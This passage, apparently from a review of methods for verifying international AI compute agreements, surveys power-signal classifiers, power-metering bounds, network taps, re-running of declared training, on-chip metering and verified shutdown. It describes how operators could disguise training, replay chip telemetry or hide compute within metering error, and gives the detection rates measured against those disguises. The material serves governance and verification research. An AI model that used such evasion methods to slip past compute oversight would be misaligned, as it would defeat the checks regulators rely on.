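Checking the transcripts requires a second sample. Suppose a developer divides the transcript of a 10^25-FLOP run into 1,000 segments, and 5% of them are false. Re-running 59 random segments would expose at least one false segment with 95% probability, but it would repeat 5.9% of the training, which would take a neutral cluster of 1,000 H100s about 17 days. If the transcript were divided into 100,000 segments instead, re-running 59 would take four hours. But the developer would have to save the model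 at the start of every segment, so the storage needed for a 70-billion-parameter model would rise from 140 terabytes to 14 petabytes.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but Shavit thought they were too inefficient for training runs of this size. He left the design of a provably secure and efficient transcript check to future work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that snapshots on the chip would take one to five years to develop.

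### Provider records and visits

Besides chip-hours, cloud companies already record each customer's network layout, power draw and data traffic. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. The records show whether a customer's chips had the fast connections that a large training run needs, but a busy chatbot can use the same equipment.

Some people think that inspections could make up for much of what technical checks miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside a lab's staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make it extremely difficult to train an unapproved model unnoticed. Inspectors can learn little from watching a machine run, so most of their evidence would have to come from the staff.

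### Recognising training from its power use

Training and inference load a chip differently. In each training step, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards through it to calculate how to adjust the parameters, and then updates them. Inference needs only the forward part. The backward part takes about twice as many operations as the forward part. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so it shows up on a power trace as a drop in power.

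An earlier classifier that Ansari cites used power, network and chip-activity data from a shared computing cluster to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. The cluster's users were not trying to hide anything. Ansari noted in April 2026 that researchers had not systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, but three studies have since done so.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier meant to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and, over five rounds, alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all but one family of disguises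 and tested it on the family left out, repeating this for each family. It detected fewer than 90% of cases in five of the 20 families.

These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping their own probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and 680 more of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

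*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a single power meter for a whole building, since putting a probe on every chip would be a large installation. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. A detection program uses a technique borrowed from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. However, the power data was simulated, and anything else with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

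| Test | Signal | Result without disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier | Power, network and chip activity | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter (simulated) | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods |

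Even at the error rate measured on undisguised work, the classifier would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips were all answering ordinary queries, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would flag about 300 of them in each round of checks. The total number of flags can be more informative than any single flag. If 750 of the chips were running training with the hardest disguise, the classifier would miss more than half of them but still flag about 320, roughly doubling the total. Comparing totals works only if the verifier knows the data centre's normal false-alarm rate and that rate stays steady.

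Longer observation also helps. The disguise that hid training in 73% of five-minute periods failed in at least 87% of simulated runs when the program watched for a whole day, with false alarms in 0.1% of honest runs. In small training experiments, the disguised training also needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss as ordinary training.

### Comparing the signal with the declaration

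A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including disguises that nobody has used yet. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded an H200 doing only permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) and had a program flag anything that looked different.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, even though it had been given no examples of training or of any disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. However, the test was too short to measure the rate well, as it included less than half an hour of answer-writing.

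The method depends on what is in the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip idled, so a verifier would notice the mistake at once. Training that gets into the recordings is more dangerous. The program sets its alarm level so that 5% of a set of permitted recordings exceed it. Once training makes up about 5% of that set, the alarm level rises to the level of training. Detection of one kind of hidden run then fell to zero, with no extra false alarms to warn the verifier.

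Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make these recordings, and later give the program known examples of training to see whether it reacts. They would need several sessions, because with recordings from a single day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and the program was in alarm almost all the time during ordinary scientific computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

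The experiment used one chip and one very small model, with 168 million parameters. A cloud company runs many models under changing loads, and the recordings would have to include every one of them.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

A verifier may care less about the kind of work than about the amount. Every operation uses energy, so it seems that a power meter should limit how much hidden work is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the limit is loose, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

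hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The full formula adds a smaller term for uncertain overheads such as cooling, and the hidden work must also fit into the chips' spare time. Suppose declared work takes up 60% of a cluster's capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses at least 0.75. From the meter reading alone, the verifier cannot rule out hidden work equal to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 40% of capacity. If the verifier re-runs the declared work and finds that it uses between 1.0 and 1.1 units, that limit falls to 8%.

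On Nvidia A100s, the upper bound on hidden work was 116% of capacity. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a shorter number format that runs faster than the declared one. It combines worst cases that might not occur together, but a schedule built to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41%. With re-running and the tightest other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

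If the 5.9% figure also applied to a data centre with 10,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 1.8 × 10^25 hidden operations a year, more than the European threshold for systemic risk. Power metering can therefore support a rule about very large runs, but it can't enforce a low compute limit in a large data centre.

### Watching the network

Network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips, would let a verifier check whether that traffic fits the declared job. Even without taps, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training, though on machines with at most eight data-centre chips. A tap could provide much stronger evidence because it copies the actual data the chips exchange.

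Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions of these checks to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. They list the main analytical problem as unsolved, which is to prove from all the traffic in a cluster that it ran only the declared job. The amount of traffic may also become a weaker clue to how chips are used. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

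The lines that leave the building are easier to monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a tap that hashes everything entering or leaving on these lines. The verifier receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the operator must take the matching data to a secured facility that checks them against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

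The tap should prevent anyone from getting a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not stop the training itself. It would also rewrite unused parts of messages and even out their timing, because either could carry hidden data. Sending a 70-billion-parameter model over a hidden channel would take 13 days at one million bits a second, but 35 years at a thousand bits a second.

So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Guards would still have to make sure that no other cable, radio or storage device carries data out of the building, and someone could still use a model inside the building without moving it out.

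### Re-running part of a declared job

Re-running a declared job gives the verifier the most information about it. Scher and Thiergart say re-running can confirm practically any property of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data.

Two honest runs rarely give exactly the same numbers, which makes them hard to compare. Chips round off results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which thousands of processors finish their work. Engineers can force the order, but this can slow training down. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients, the adjustments that each training step makes to the parameters, and accepts differences up to a limit based on experiments. Honest developers fail the check if the limit is too narrow, but a dishonest developer can hide changes within a limit that is too wide.

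*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines re-running training updates with signed records. The verifier first checks that known software signed the record, then that the finished model matches it. Finally, it re-runs randomly chosen updates to see whether they produce the recorded results. The developer must commit to the record before learning which updates will be re-run, so it can't record only those accurately.

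*OVIG* also explains why mathematical proofs have not replaced re-running. The proofs can give strong guarantees about the arithmetic, but they still take a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models.

Re-running a declared job shows that it is genuine, but other jobs may have run alongside it. The verifier therefore has to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the missing fifth may be idle time, inefficient software or a hidden run. Power and network measurements can help distinguish between these explanations.

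### Signed records and counters inside the chip

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change, then sign a report of which software ran there. Nvidia's H100 does this with built-in keys. A regulator could use such reports to confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test or stayed below a compute limit.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this possible today on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would. Without that coverage, the reports can cover a small test but not a large training run. Similar protection in Intel processors has had repeated security flaws. A valid signature is almost never wrong by accident, so a false alarm rate means little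 for signed reports, but someone who breaks the protection could produce any number of false reports that look genuine.

On-chip metering would count operations directly. Ansari describes three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for finding software faults and the operator can reach them through firmware.
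- **Many small security blocks.** Each block would count down an allowance and check a licence, much as in offline licensing. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- **A separate guarantee processor.** This would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor its instructions and data. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of blocks, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

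*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what a guarantee processor could read from a chip. The chip's memory would support claims about the model's design, and its instructions would show what kind of work it is doing, provided it actually executes them. Power use is harder to fake without physically altering the hardware. According to a study that Ansari cites, no working prototype of on-chip metering existed, so there is no measured error rate.

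### Six layers for two sides that don't trust each other

If American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre that uses American chips, the Chinese operator may fear that the chips' security features send secrets abroad, and the inspectors may fear that the operator has altered the chips. If the chips are Chinese, the inspectors would have to trust reports signed by hardware the other side designed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique can assure a buyer that a highly capable opponent has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

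Baker and colleagues respond with six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log and sign traces of their work | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices check traffic between chips against the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware |
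| Analogue sensors | Power and other measurements, combined with re-running | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other states can't easily check it |

Only the first layer depends on features inside the AI chips. The taps and sensors are separate devices that both sides could examine and guard, and the other three layers need no special hardware.

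Using several layers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If each of three technical layers missed a given violation 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. If there were also a 10% chance of a fault that defeats all three, they would miss it about 12% of the time. Such a fault is plausible because the plans for both taps and sensors rely on trusted clusters to analyse the data. Cankaya and colleagues reduce the risk in their device by using passive glass splitters, which let each side watch the same light signal without being able to change it.

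After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expect that, until engineers have built and attacked real versions of the technical layers, a determined state could get round them.

### What is ready and what is not

Ansari (April 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. The ratings below are for the mechanisms relevant to declared chips.

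| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Provider records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Classification of work | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Signed records from secure hardware | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training by snapshots and re-running | Needs research and development |
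| On-chip metering | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready rely on a cooperative company or the law of one country. An agreement between rivals would most need proof of training, on-chip metering and hardware that can enforce a limit, which are among the least mature mechanisms.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. The later experiments with disguised training support the near-term rating for classification, since they detected most disguises but have so far been run only on small machines, on single chips and in simulations. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's September review of controls on running models, similarly found that 15 of its 20 mechanisms already had a commercial basis, but none was adequate against a state that ran the models itself.

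Ansari also cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then the chip industry may be less concentrated, and metered compute would be a weaker indicator of capability. Even at the slow estimate of a threefold fall each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 420-fold between January 2027 and mid-2032.

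### Secrets and seals

Developers won't accept a check that reveals their models, so most of the designs leave the data with the developer and give the verifier only hashes. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the developer then loads a random selection of the original data into a secure facility, which may release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects such a facility to need serious investment in security if it handles the most valuable models.

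Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and weights. A slower probe should reveal less, and their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. This suggests that a verifier could limit the probe to the readings needed to tell training from inference.

The equipment also has to survive for years in a building that the other side controls, so it needs to reveal tampering. A sealed enclosure could erase its keys when somebody opens it, so that it can no longer sign valid reports. Inspectors would not learn what happened inside, but they would know not to rely on that device.

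Equipment that can also switch chips off raises the same concern about concentrated power as offline licensing. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, and would leave small-scale computing alone.

### Verified shutdown

If none of these checks is good enough, the two sides can agree to switch chips off. This is much easier to verify than a limit on what the chips do, because a data centre that is off should draw almost no power. If a meter at a site with 10,000 H100s missed 1% of the full load, the missed power could run only about 100 chips, too few for a large training run.

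The closest experiment tested chips that were on but idle. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling, but the idle signal varied from day to day, and the program flagged 9% of the idle recordings from another day. Cutting the power avoids that problem, but inspectors would have to seal the backup generators as well as the grid connection, and count the chips regularly to make sure nobody moves them to another building.

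A full shutdown also stops everything else the chips are used for, including hospitals' image analysis and companies' chatbots. Governments are more likely to accept this for a few buildings after an unexplained alarm than for a whole industry. Inspectors could instead physically disconnect most of the chips. With 100 H100s left on, the operator could still serve some users, and the verifier would not need to know what those chips were doing.
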